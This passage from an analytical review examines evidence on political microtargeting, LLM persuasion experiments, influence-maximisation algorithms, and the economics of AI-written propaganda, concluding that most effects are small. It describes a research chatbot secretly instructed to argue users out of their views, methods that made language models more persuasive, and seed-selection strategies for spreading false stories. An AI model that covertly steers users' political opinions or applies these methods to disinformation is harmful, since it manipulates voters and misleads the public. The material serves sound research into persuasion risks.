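The campaign's estimated effect on average turnout was −0.06 percentage points (standard error 0.12), so any overall effect was very small. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people with a Trump score of 30–40 and fell by 0.3 points among those with a score of 60–70. This 0.7-point difference is only just statistically significant. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites such results as a reason not to rely on averages alone, since opposite effects on two groups can cancel out.

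These effects were expensive. If every extra voter in the first group chose Biden and every missing voter in the second would have chosen Trump, the campaign gained about 3,100 net votes across five states, at roughly $2,900 per vote. The true number of votes could be much lower, because about a third of people with a score of 35 support Trump. However, the calculation leaves out people who would have voted anyway but switched candidates, which was the campaign's main aim. Aggarwal and colleagues could not count them because they had records of who voted but not of whom they voted for.

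### Taking the advertisements away

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta, which could not block publication, on *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026). For the six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta replaced all political advertisements with other advertisements for random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users who had agreed to take part.

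The researchers found no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation, donations, trust in the election or opinions of Trump. The results rule out effects on opinions of Trump larger than 0.024 standard deviations, a very small fraction of the usual difference between two people. Facebook users whose feeds stayed the same saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week.

Another group of Facebook users had only their list-targeted advertisements removed. Campaigns aim these advertisements using their own data, such as an uploaded list of voters. This is the closest anyone has come to testing campaigns' own targeting data in a real election. The removal cut the number of presidential advertisements people saw from 4.7 a week to 0.55, by the narrower of two definitions. If these advertisements were unusually powerful, removing them should have had a measurable effect.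 The only sign of one was a small shift towards Trump, which was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested. The group that lost all political advertisements showed no such shift.

These results reflect how campaigns used targeting. A campaign that used the same tools to find persuadable people might have had more effect. Only 26% of the presidential advertisements that Facebook users saw were meant to persuade, while 46% asked for donations. Most of the advertisements went to the party's own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than people who had made up their minds.

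Using the broader definition of a presidential advertisement, Allcott and colleagues estimated that $1,000 of extra spending produced 14 net votes, with a 95% interval from −1 to 30. A voter who switches sides counts as two. They compare this with an estimate of about six votes per $1,000 for television. The experiment was large enough to rule out a big swing in the election, but not precise enough to show whether the advertisements were good value for money or worthless. It also covered only the last weeks of a polarised race, when few people were still deciding.

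### When targeting can help

Targeting the message helps only if different people respond best to different messages. If $\tau_a(x)$ is the effect of advertisement $a$ on people with traits $x$, the most that a campaign can gain by choosing an advertisement for each type of person is

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \tau_a(x)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[\tau_a(x)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all voters. The first term gives each person the advertisement that works best on people like them. The second gives everyone the advertisement that works best on average.

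Tailoring advertisements to groups of voters helps only when different advertisements work best for different groups. Suppose advertisement A moves young voters by 3 points and old voters by 1, while advertisement B moves young voters by 1 and old voters by 3. With equal numbers of young and old voters, showing everyone the same advertisement moves them by 2 points on average, and showing each group the one that works better for it raises the average to 3. Now suppose A moves young voters by 3 points and old voters by 2, while B moves both by 1. A is best for both groups, so tailoring gains nothing, but a campaign short of money could still use young voters' stronger response to decide whom to contact.

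Many political scientists doubt that $G$ is large. In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa cites a large study by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, who found that the effects of American presidential advertisements varied little between people or between advertisements.

### Choosing among existing advertisements

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tested microtargeting in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023). In the first phase, more than 23,000 people saw either one of many video advertisements about an immigration bill or universal basic income, or only basic information. The researchers used their responses to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom. In the second phase, over 5,000 new people each saw the advertisement the model chose for them, the best single advertisement from the first phase, a random advertisement,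 or only the basic information.

According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, choosing which advertisement people see by one trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Using more traits, up to four, added no further benefit. The advantage varied greatly between the two policies advertised and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

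One possible reason is a shortage of data. A single yes-or-no trait divides the test subjects into two groups, and four such traits divide them into 16. Each group then has an eighth as many people, and the standard error of each estimated effect is nearly three times as large. A model can pool information across groups, but that can't fully make up for their smaller size. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that a company selling widgets can see who bought one and keep improving its targeting, while a campaign has much more trouble finding out how people voted.

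Jacobs-Harukawa found a larger effect in a smaller experiment on 28 October 2020. The first 1,416 valid participants each saw one of five real anti-Biden advertisements, chosen at random. Jacobs-Harukawa used their responses to train a standard machine-learning model to predict a person's opinion of Biden from the advertisement they saw and nine survey answers, including age, race, income, ideology and party. The model then selected, for each of 845 further participants, the advertisement it predicted would lower their opinion of Biden most.

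Choosing advertisements with the model instead of at random had no significant effect on average or on supporters of either party. Among people with no party who hadn't voted yet, the share who intended to vote for Biden was 7.1 percentage points lower with the model's choices, and the share who disliked him was 8.7 points higher. The model used all five advertisements, and Jacobs-Harukawa calculated that 98% of the effect came from matching advertisements to people better rather than from showing the strongest one more often.

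The 7.1-point result is weak evidence that targeting can move seven in a hundred undecided voters. The experiment assigned people to conditions by when they took the survey rather than at random, although the switch between conditions took less than an hour and people in the two conditions were similar on the traits measured. Only two of the nine main comparisons (three outcomes for each of three groups) were significant at the 5% level, and the effect on voting intention was no longer significant with a different type of regression. The experiment is worth repeating on a larger sample with proper random assignment.

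### Matching personalities

Cambridge Analytica became famous for the idea of matching messages to personality. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz and colleagues tested this idea in three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. The campaigns advertised consumer products rather than political candidates. The researchers used Likes to find audiences who were probably extraverted or introverted, or more or less open to new experiences. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

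Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that the comparison was not random, because Facebook's delivery algorithm chose who in each audience saw each advertisement. The skew that Ali and colleagues later measured shows that the people who saw a matched advertisement could have differed from those who saw a mismatched one in ways unrelated to personality. Good matching may well have produced some of the extra clicks, but the design can't show how many.

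Survey experiments avoid this problem because the researcher controls who sees which message. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found that political advertisements were slightly but consistently more persuasive when they fitted people's personalities, and showed that generative AI could automate the matching. From the typical mismatch in their data, they estimated that better-matched style would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000.

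That figure counts people as "persuaded" if they rated an advertisement's persuasiveness above the midpoint of a five-point scale. It does not measure votes, and a person can find an advertisement persuasive and still vote as before. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three further studies in which personality-matched advertisements kept their advantage despite pop-up warnings.

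### Messages written for one person

A language model can write a new message for each person, so a campaign no longer has to choose from a handful of advertisements. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested this with GPT-4 and 8,587 people. Participants gave up to nine personal details, including age, sex and party, and GPT-4 wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four policies while they waited.

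| Policy | Effect of tailored message | Effect of generic message |
|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 points | 6.4 points |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 points | 11.9 points |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 points | 8.4 points |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Weighted average | 4.8 points | 6.2 points |

Generic messages were more persuasive on average than tailored ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. On China and NATO, the generic message was significantly better. Messages that used nine facts about a person did no better than messages that used one. Messages tailored to the wrong traits still persuaded people, but only about half as much as generic ones.

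Hackenburg and Margetts offer several explanations. The best argument for a policy may be the same for nearly everyone. GPT-4 may also have represented the beliefs of particular groups inaccurately, or it may have treated all members of a group, such as Democrats, as alike and produced messages that felt like stereotypes.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also tested whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. In two experiments with about 1,800 people each, GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or on teachers expressing political views in class. Some participants read one generic message, and others read one tailored to them. The rest had a six-turn exchange in which GPT-4 either argued directly or asked questions that encouraged them to find their own reasons to change their minds.

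Most of these approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring nor conversation was clearly better than the generic message, and the questioning approach was often the weakest. The experiments could detect differences of about two points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit from tailoring. Participants' willingness to vote for an imaginary candidate who shared GPT-4's position rose by a similar amount. Argyle and colleagues caution that earlier research on microtargeting found different results for voting intentions and actual votes.

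The most widely quoted evidence for personalisation comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which Salvi and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant. Participants had about 80% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's position when they debated GPT-4 with these facts than when they debated a human without them. GPT-4 without the facts was not clearly more persuasive than a human.

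This is weaker evidence for personalisation than it sounds, because both comparisons are with humans. One can be statistically significant and the other not, even if the difference between the two results is small or uncertain. Each condition had only about 150 people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined this study with six others, covering 17,422 people in total, and found that language models and humans were about equally persuasive on average, but that results varied widely between studies.

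### What made the most difference

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran by far the largest of these experiments, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). They had 76,977 adults in Britain talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

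The researchers tested three methods of personalisation. The first put the participant's starting opinion and reasons in the model's instructions. The second trained the model on conversations that came with personal data, and the third used another model with such data to choose each reply. For the second and third methods, the data also included nine facts such as age, sex, ideology and party. Averaged over all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, a gain of about 5%. No single method added more than one point in any of the studies.

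Other changes had larger effects:

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.4 points |
| Training the model with ten times the computation | 1.6 points |
| Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 points |

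The comparison is only rough because the baselines differ from row to row. Choosing among draft replies requires a prediction of which one will persuade, but no information about the reader. For open models, its effect was about five times that of personalisation. It helped the leading commercial models much less, by about 0.6 points.

At least a third of the persuasive effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their statements less accurate, which is a concern for disinformation even without targeting.

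### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they compared tailored messages with different things.

| Experiment | Format | Tailored messages compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | Existing video advertisement | The best single advertisement |
| Jacobs-Harukawa | Existing video advertisement | A random advertisement |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One written message | A generic message by the same model |
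| Argyle and colleagues | One written message | A generic message by the same model |
| Salvi and colleagues | Debate | A human without personal data |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation | Similar conversations without personal data |

Outperforming a random advertisement is weak evidence that targeting helps, because a campaign can always test its advertisements and show everyone the best one. Comparisons with human debaters do not isolate the effect of personal data, since a language model may win for other reasons, such as knowing more facts. The cleanest comparisons use the same model with and without personal data, and in these the gain from personalisation ranges from slightly negative to less than one point.

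Tappin and colleagues also used a demanding comparison and still found a large advantage. Their model was trained on thousands of reactions to predict which advertisements worked on which people, whereas GPT-4's tailoring relied only on guesses about what would appeal to, say, a religious Democrat over 50. This may be the most important difference for a campaign, because it suggests that knowing a person's traits helps little without experiments on how people with those traits respond.

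The format of a message also matters, though the evidence conflicts. Argyle and colleagues found no advantage for conversation, while Hackenburg and colleagues found an advantage of about three points. Argyle's study covered two of the most divisive topics in American politics, in exchanges of six turns. Hackenburg's British conversations covered hundreds of issues, many of them less familiar, and lasted nine minutes on average. A debater also hears objections and can answer them, so the conversation itself reveals part of what a profile would provide.

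In nearly all the survey experiments, participants reported their own traits, so the tailoring used much more accurate data than anything a graph model infers from friends. If a message tailored to someone's actual party and age does no better than a generic one, a message tailored to a calibrated estimate of those traits is unlikely to do better. A social graph could reveal something these surveys didn't ask about, such as which of a person's friends disagree with them. Argyle and colleagues allow that some hard-to-obtain background information might work better than the traits they used, but researchers found none in these experiments.

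### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues

Most of this evidence comes from people whom researchers paid for their attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared a survey experiment with ordinary AI use, among the same people and on the same issue.

They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided the users into three groups for eight weeks:

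- One group had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- One group had an ordinary chatbot.
- One group had an ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, a single conversation in which another chatbot openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. On a hypothetical ballot proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the overt conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert chatbot by 1 point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

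One reason for the gap was that basic income rarely came up in conversation. The researchers had picked the topic because it fits naturally into conversations about work, money and AI. They also had reason to think that opinions on it were easy to change. In experiments by Tappin and colleagues, even random advertisements shifted them, while opinions on immigration shifted clearly only with targeting. But after five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, but by the end 40% had still never seen basic income mentioned.

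The covert message also had less effect on the people who received it. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among people who received it because of the experiment, less than a fifth of the overt effect. Sentences mentioning basic income typically totaled 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

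Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. A company that pushed harder to get a larger effect would probably lose more users.

### From surveys to real life

The covert effect was about 9% of the overt one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* includes expert guesses of how much of an advertisement's survey effect carries over to real life, and 9% falls between the lowest guess (1%) and the median (14%).

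The 9% figure can't serve as a general conversion rate because the two groups differed in what the chatbot said as well as in the setting. The ratio therefore combines the effects of a weaker message and fewer chances to deliver it. The survey effect also varied between language models. When Velez and colleagues ran similar overt conversations with people from a paid survey website, the effect was 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another.

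The experiment also tested a chatbot rather than advertisements. A chatbot can deliver a political message only when the user raises a suitable topic, and only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the 2026 midterm elections. A campaign can deliver its message more easily, because it can buy advertisements that appear whatever the user is doing. But an advertisement gets a few seconds of attention, can't answer objections and competes with the other side's advertisements. A survey measures the effect on people who receive a message and pay attention to it, so a campaign has to multiply that effect by the chance that both happen to estimate its own effect.

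The experiment may have understated the risk because its instructions were deliberately restrained, the researchers didn't train the models to be persuasive, and participants knew they were in a study. It may also have overstated the risk, since participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week about anything they liked, on a platform designed to create openings for persuasion. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election.

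### A small effect in a close election

Jacobs-Harukawa estimates that the effect in his experiment would have been enough to reverse the 2020 result in Arizona, where Biden won by 0.3 percentage points. About 35% of voters there are registered without a party. If Biden's support among them had fallen by 7.1 points, his share of the whole vote would have fallen by about 2.5 points, more than eight times his margin.

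That assumes the advertisements work as well in real life as in a survey and reach every voter without a party. If only 14% of the effect survives, Biden's share falls by 0.35 points, just enough to change the winner. If 1% survives, it falls by 0.025 points, a twelfth of the margin. The experts' estimates of this one quantity therefore range from enough to change the winner to too little to notice, and the experiment's weaknesses add further uncertainty.

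Many other things can also decide a close election. Hewitt and colleagues found in simulations that choosing an above-average advertisement over a below-average one could easily determine the outcome, and campaigns can make that choice without personal data. The effects of a method may cancel out if both campaigns use it, but not if only one can afford it.

The number of votes that targeting adds depends on which experiment better reflects a real campaign. If generic advertisements raised a candidate's support by 0.1 percentage points among 3 million voters, the candidate would gain 3,000 votes. Personalisation would add 150 votes if it increased that effect by 5%, as in the British conversations. Choosing the right advertisement would add 2,100 votes if it increased the effect by 70%, as in the best case that Tappin and colleagues found, and that could matter in a nearly tied state.

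In that best case, however, targeting on a single trait was enough. A campaign could gain most of those 2,100 votes without a graph model where the registration roll already shows each voter's party.

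## How the same predictions could serve disinformation

A campaign that buys advertising pays for each view, and the platform chooses which members of the audience see the message. Ordinary posts avoid both constraints. They cost almost nothing to publish, whoever runs the account can pretend to be anyone, and people who believe a post share it with friends for free.

Free delivery makes cheaper scoring more valuable to a disinformation operation, as it does to a campaign. Precise probabilities matter less to the operation, because an anonymous account has no votes to lose by sending someone the wrong message. The main risk is that the recipient might report the account.

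Someone spreading false stories could still use predictions to find people who are likely to believe the stories or whose sharing would spread them furthest.

### Finding people who would believe a story

In *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024) estimated how many Twitter users both saw a news story and were likely to believe it. They built the method to measure the harm caused by false stories and test what platforms could do about it. Between November 2019 and February 2020, they collected 139 of the most popular articles from mainstream and fringe news sources. Professional fact-checkers rated 37 of them false or misleading and 102 true.

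For each article, the researchers found the users who had shared it and counted all their followers as exposed. They placed these users on a left–right line using the accounts they followed, much as Barberá had done, and filled gaps with estimates from the users' connections. Within 48 hours of publication, they also asked about 90 Americans whether the article was true. The number of receptive users for article $j$ is then

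$$r_j = \sum_i x_{ij}\,p_{ij}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the number of exposed users in ideological group $i$, and $p_{ij}$ is the share of survey respondents in that group who believed the article. If 100 liberals and 100 conservatives saw a story, and 40% of liberals and 10% of conservatives in the survey believed it, the estimate is 50 receptive users.

The 37 false articles had 16.5 million potential exposures, of which 5.8 million (35%) were to receptive users. The true articles had 492 million, of which 375 million (76%) were to receptive users. These counts are upper bounds because many followers never see a given post.

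Users who were receptive to false stories tended to have more extreme views and to see the stories early. About 43% of the users exposed in the first hour were receptive, compared with 38% of those exposed in the 24th hour. The survey answers were fixed, so the whole decline came from a change in who saw the story. Homophily probably explains this change, since the first readers follow the first people to share the story and resemble them. A false story therefore reaches some receptive users without anyone predicting who they are.

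The method is better suited to measuring harm than to choosing targets. It can estimate that 40% of the exposed liberals would believe a story, but it can't identify which 40%, which targeting requires. The group percentages are also rough. If 90 respondents fall into five equal groups, each percentage comes from 18 people and has a standard error of about 12 points.

People can also believe a story without changing their vote. Tokita and colleagues found that people were most likely to believe stories that favoured their own side. A committed partisan who believes one more bad story about the other party will probably still vote the same way. The list of receptive people would overlap heavily with existing supporters, so it would be more useful for finding people who might share a story than for finding people whose votes might change.

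The researchers used their estimates to simulate countermeasures. Making posts with false articles 75% less likely to appear in people's feeds cut exposure among receptive users by 68% if it began immediately, but by 25% or less after a delay of more than ten hours.

### Choosing where to start

Influence maximisation is the problem of choosing a few people to give a message to first so that it spreads as far as possible. In the most common model, everyone who gets the message has one chance to pass it to each neighbour, and each tie has its own probability of success. The task is to choose the set $S$ of $k$ starting people that maximises $\sigma(S)$, the average number of people the message reaches.

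There are about $10^{33}$ ways to choose 10 people from 10,000, which is too many to check. A greedy algorithm instead picks the person with the greatest reach, then keeps adding whoever increases the total reach most until it has $k$ people. This works fairly well because reach has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. A new starting person adds less when the others already reach some of the same people.

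Diminishing returns also guarantee a minimum result. At every step, at least one member of the best possible set would close at least $1/k$ of the gap between the current reach and the best reach. The greedy choice does at least as well, so each step leaves at most $1 - 1/k$ of the gap. After $k$ steps,

$$\sigma(S_{\text{greedy}}) \;\ge\; \left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^k\right]\sigma(S^*) \;\ge\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right)\sigma(S^*) \;\approx\; 0.63\,\sigma(S^*)$$

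where $S^*$ is the best set.

Suppose Ann reaches people 1 to 5, Bob reaches people 6 to 10, and Carol reaches people 3 to 8. To choose two of them, the greedy algorithm takes Carol first because she reaches six people, then Ann or Bob, who adds two more people. This pair reaches eight people, while Ann and Bob together would have reached all ten.

### Starting points in an election

*Controlling Elections through Social Influence* (Wilder and Vorobeychik, 2017) applies this to an attacker who spreads a message, such as a false news story, to help one candidate. Everyone the message influences moves that candidate up one place in their ranking. In a two-candidate race, each of the rival's supporters it influences switches sides. The margin then changes by two votes, because the candidate gains one and the rival loses one.

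The 63% guarantee still holds if the attacker wants the largest expected margin in a two-candidate race, but not if the attacker wants the highest probability of winning. Suppose a candidate needs ten more votes and each starting person brings one. The chance of winning doesn't change until the tenth person is added, so a greedy algorithm has no basis for choosing the first nine. Wilder and Vorobeychik proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best probability, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

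The greedy approach did much better in practice than the theory guarantees. On four networks of 1,224 to 2,888 nodes, it achieved at least 98.8% of the best margin with two candidates and at least 73% with up to ten. The paper concludes that this kind of attack is a salient threat to election integrity.

That conclusion depends on what the model assumes about persuasion. In the model, every opponent influenced by a message switches sides, so influencing 10,000 opponents changes the margin by 20,000 votes. If only 0.1% of them switched, the margin would change by 20. The experiments also used randomly generated voter preferences, and opponents of the candidate passed on the message as readily as supporters did. In the Twitter study, people mostly believed stories that suited their own side, so opponents would probably share the message less.

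*Opinion Diffusion and Campaigning on Society Graphs* (Faliszewski, Koutecký and colleagues, 2020) models a network of groups of like-minded voters rather than individuals. A group changes its mind when a large enough neighbouring group disagrees with it. An algorithm can usually find the cheapest way to make a candidate win, and its running time grows very slowly with the number of voters. An attacker who planned this way would need good data on groups, which polls can provide, and would have little use for a calibrated estimate for each person.

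One of the paper's examples also shows that such plans can be fragile, because the result can depend on the order in which groups reconsider their opinions. The example has 146 voters, three candidates and no campaign. In one order, 115 voters end up with candidate C as their first choice, while in another, 115 end up with candidate A.

### When the tie strengths are guesses

A planner can't observe the probability that one person will influence another, and has to estimate it from past behaviour. This probability also changes with the topic. Small errors in the estimate can matter a great deal because spread has a tipping point. A message dies out if each person passes it to fewer than one other on average, but it can reach a large part of the network if the average is above one.

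He and Kempe (2015), in *Stability of Influence Maximization*, illustrate this with two separate groups that look identical to the planner. Suppose each group has 10,000 people, and the planner estimates that each person passes the message to one other person on average. The true average is 0.9 in one group and 1.1 in the other. A message that starts with one random person will reach about 10 people on average in the first group and roughly 300 in the second. The planner is only about 10% wrong about each group but has no reason to prefer the second.

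He and Kempe then tested how much errors of 1% to 50% could distort the estimated spread on artificial networks, a network of scientific collaborations, and retweets about the 2010 Haiti earthquake. Errors above 20%, which they consider common, could significantly distort the best choice. Their tests can only underestimate the problem. The paper replaces a 2014 version whose main theoretical claim was wrong. The corrected result is more pessimistic, because even estimating how far the errors could mislead a planner is computationally intractable in the worst case.

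Errors can lead the planner to choose badly when many ties share them. For example, if one community posts less than others, a model might underestimate all of its ties at once. If the errors on different ties are independent, the planner can use the average probability for each tie and choose just as well as before. An uncertainty model would therefore help only if it captured shared errors, which a separate margin of error for each tie doesn't do.

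Planners can also hedge. He and Kempe (2016), in *Robust Influence Maximization*, suppose that the planner has several possible models of how a message spreads and doesn't know which is right. A set of starting people gets the score

$$\rho(S) = \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma} \frac{\sigma(S)}{\sigma(S^*_\sigma)}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the collection of possible models and $S^*_\sigma$ is the best set if model $\sigma$ is right. If a set achieves 90% of the best reach under one model and 60% under another, its score is 0.6.

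In the worst case, this problem is intractable unless the planner can use many more starting people. It was easier on real networks. The researchers built separate Twitter networks for five topics, including US politics and the Iranian election, and separate networks of news sites and blogs for six months. Even with simple methods, a planner who didn't know the true network could do at least as well as the best known choice for that network by using 50% more starting people, such as 15 instead of 10.

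In these tests, better knowledge of the network would save at most about a third of the starting points. That matters little if the starting points are cheap accounts, and more if they are people whom someone has to recruit. But the Twitter networks had only 100 or 250 users. The researchers also set the probability of passing on a message themselves, so the tests covered uncertainty about who influences whom, but not about whether the message would spread at all.

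### What spreads in practice

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) measured how a political message spreads between friends. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a reminder to vote, a button to report that they had voted, and pictures of friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 users saw the same message without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

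The reminder with friends' pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points (standard error 0.17). The reminder without them had no measurable effect.

The message also affected people's close friends, whom the researchers identified by how often they interacted on the site. Each close friend who got the message raised a user's probability of voting by 0.22 percentage points, slightly outside the range that chance alone would usually produce. Close friends made up 7% of friendships, and the other 93% had no detectable influence on voting. The researchers estimate that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends, together 0.14% of the voting-age population.

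In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and found a direct effect of 0.24 points, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.44. They estimate that it produced 90,000 extra votes directly and 180,000 through close friends. This time they separated the reminder at the top of the page from the feed stories about friends who had voted. The reminder affected the close friends of people who saw it, but the feed stories did not.

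These experiments support the idea that much of a message's effect comes through friends, and show that a few hundred thousand people can respond to one message. They are weaker evidence about disinformation, because the message was true, came from Facebook, reached almost everybody and asked for something most people approve of. It affected whether people voted, but the researchers didn't measure whom they voted for. A fake account also starts with the kind of distant tie that had no detectable effect on voting, and can reach people's close friends only if a real person repeats the story.

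González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, examined about a billion posts that American adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Only 1.2% had 100 or more reshares, but those posts accounted for 54.5% of all views.

About 114,000 of these widely shared posts matched content that fact-checkers had rated false. They spread more slowly than other posts and through longer chains of individual users, while most other content spread from pages with many followers. Less than 1% of users produced most of the false content. The researchers think the long chains partly reflect Facebook's rules, which penalised pages and groups for repeated false posts but had a gap for individual users.

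Facebook also used emergency measures during the election to slow the spread of false and inflammatory content. The average false post in this set had 770 reshares before 9 October and 495 over the next two months, when the measures were in use. The timing doesn't prove that the measures caused the drop, and Meta didn't give the researchers full details of them. But a model of who influences whom that was fitted to summer data would probably have overestimated how far false posts would spread in the weeks around the election.

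Content that spreads widely doesn't necessarily change opinions. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists an experiment from the same collaboration, published in *Science* in 2023. According to the paper's title, reshares "amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions".

### The cost of writing the posts

Language models reduce a different cost, that of writing posts. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) used reported wages and workloads at Russian operations to estimate that propagandists pay an average of $0.44 for a short social media post, with a range of $0.06 to $1.91.

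In his main scenario, a language model writes drafts and a person approves or rejects them. Let $w$ be the hourly wage and $L$ the number of posts a person can write in an hour. If the person can review drafts $\alpha$ times as fast as they can write, each draft costs $c$ to generate, and a share $p$ of drafts is usable, the model saves money when

$$\frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + c\right) < \frac{w}{L}$$

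Because generating text costs very little, using the model is worthwhile roughly when $\alpha > 1/p$, where $\alpha$ is how many times faster a person reviews a draft than writes one, and $p$ is the share of drafts that are usable. If a quarter of the drafts are usable, the person has to review more than four times as fast as they write. On average across a wide range of assumptions, the model became worthwhile when about a quarter of its drafts were usable.

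The table uses Musser's average costs and assumes that reviewing is five times as fast as writing.

| How the posts are written | Cost per usable post | Cost of ten million |
|---|---|---|
| By a person | $0.44 | $4.4 million |
| By a model, 25% usable after review | $0.39 | $3.9 million |
| By a model, 75% usable after review | $0.13 | $1.3 million |
| By a model, with no review | $0.01 | $0.1 million |

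These figures use 2023 prices and models. Current models are much better, so the lower rows have become more realistic. Monitoring by AI companies adds little to the cost when propagandists can switch to open models. Musser estimates that even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts if an open model is 90% as reliable as the best commercial one.

Cutting the cost of prediction saves a larger share of the total when text is cheaper to produce, just as it does when delivery is cheaper. Suppose an operator wants a separate message for each of a million people, and scoring each person costs $0.001. If people write the messages, the total cost is $441,000, and a model that cuts the scoring cost by 90% saves 0.2% of it. If a language model writes them and nobody reviews the text, the total is $11,000, and the same cut saves 8%.

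Both totals leave out the cost of distribution. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing what they post. Governments were posting in bulk long before these models existed. He estimates from Twitter's public data on coordinated fake activity that operations linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets by the end of 2021, and those linked to Russia about 5 million. Some of these operations relied heavily on simple automation, so a language model would improve their posts more than it would cut their costs.

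### The GoLaxy documents

In August 2025, two researchers at Vanderbilt University described a cache of documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that appears to combine profiling with generated text. The university's Institute of National Security has since released an archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to Defense One (2025), a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls it directly.

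The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro. In an interview with Lawfare, the researchers said it collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and creates online personas. A New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database adds that the company, GoLaxy, privately claims it can target individual users precisely. Axios reported in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that GoLaxy had also built profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. Axios could not independently verify the documents, and GoLaxy denies the claims.

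In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), the Vanderbilt researchers state that GoLaxy has already used its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but they write only that the company may be preparing to expand into the United States. The American profiles are evidence of data collection, but they don't establish that anyone used them to send messages.

The profiles also concern people whose politics are mostly public. A company can find out which party a member of Congress supports without a graph neural network. Inferring the views of millions of private citizens is harder, and better-calibrated models would matter most for that task.

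A company's description of its own product can't show whether the product changes opinions. Showing that would take a randomised experiment like the ones on Facebook. GoLaxy's customers may not require such proof. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a Chinese market in which private firms supply the state with tools for censorship, surveillance and propaganda. A firm in that market can be paid for profiles and posts whether or not they persuade anyone.

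## Evidence from the 2016 US presidential election

Donald Trump lost the national vote in 2016 by about 2.9 million votes but won the presidency because he carried Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by a combined margin of about 78,000. People have credited or blamed data-driven targeting by the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, the two campaigns' own digital teams, and the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans online.

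### How Cambridge Analytica got its data

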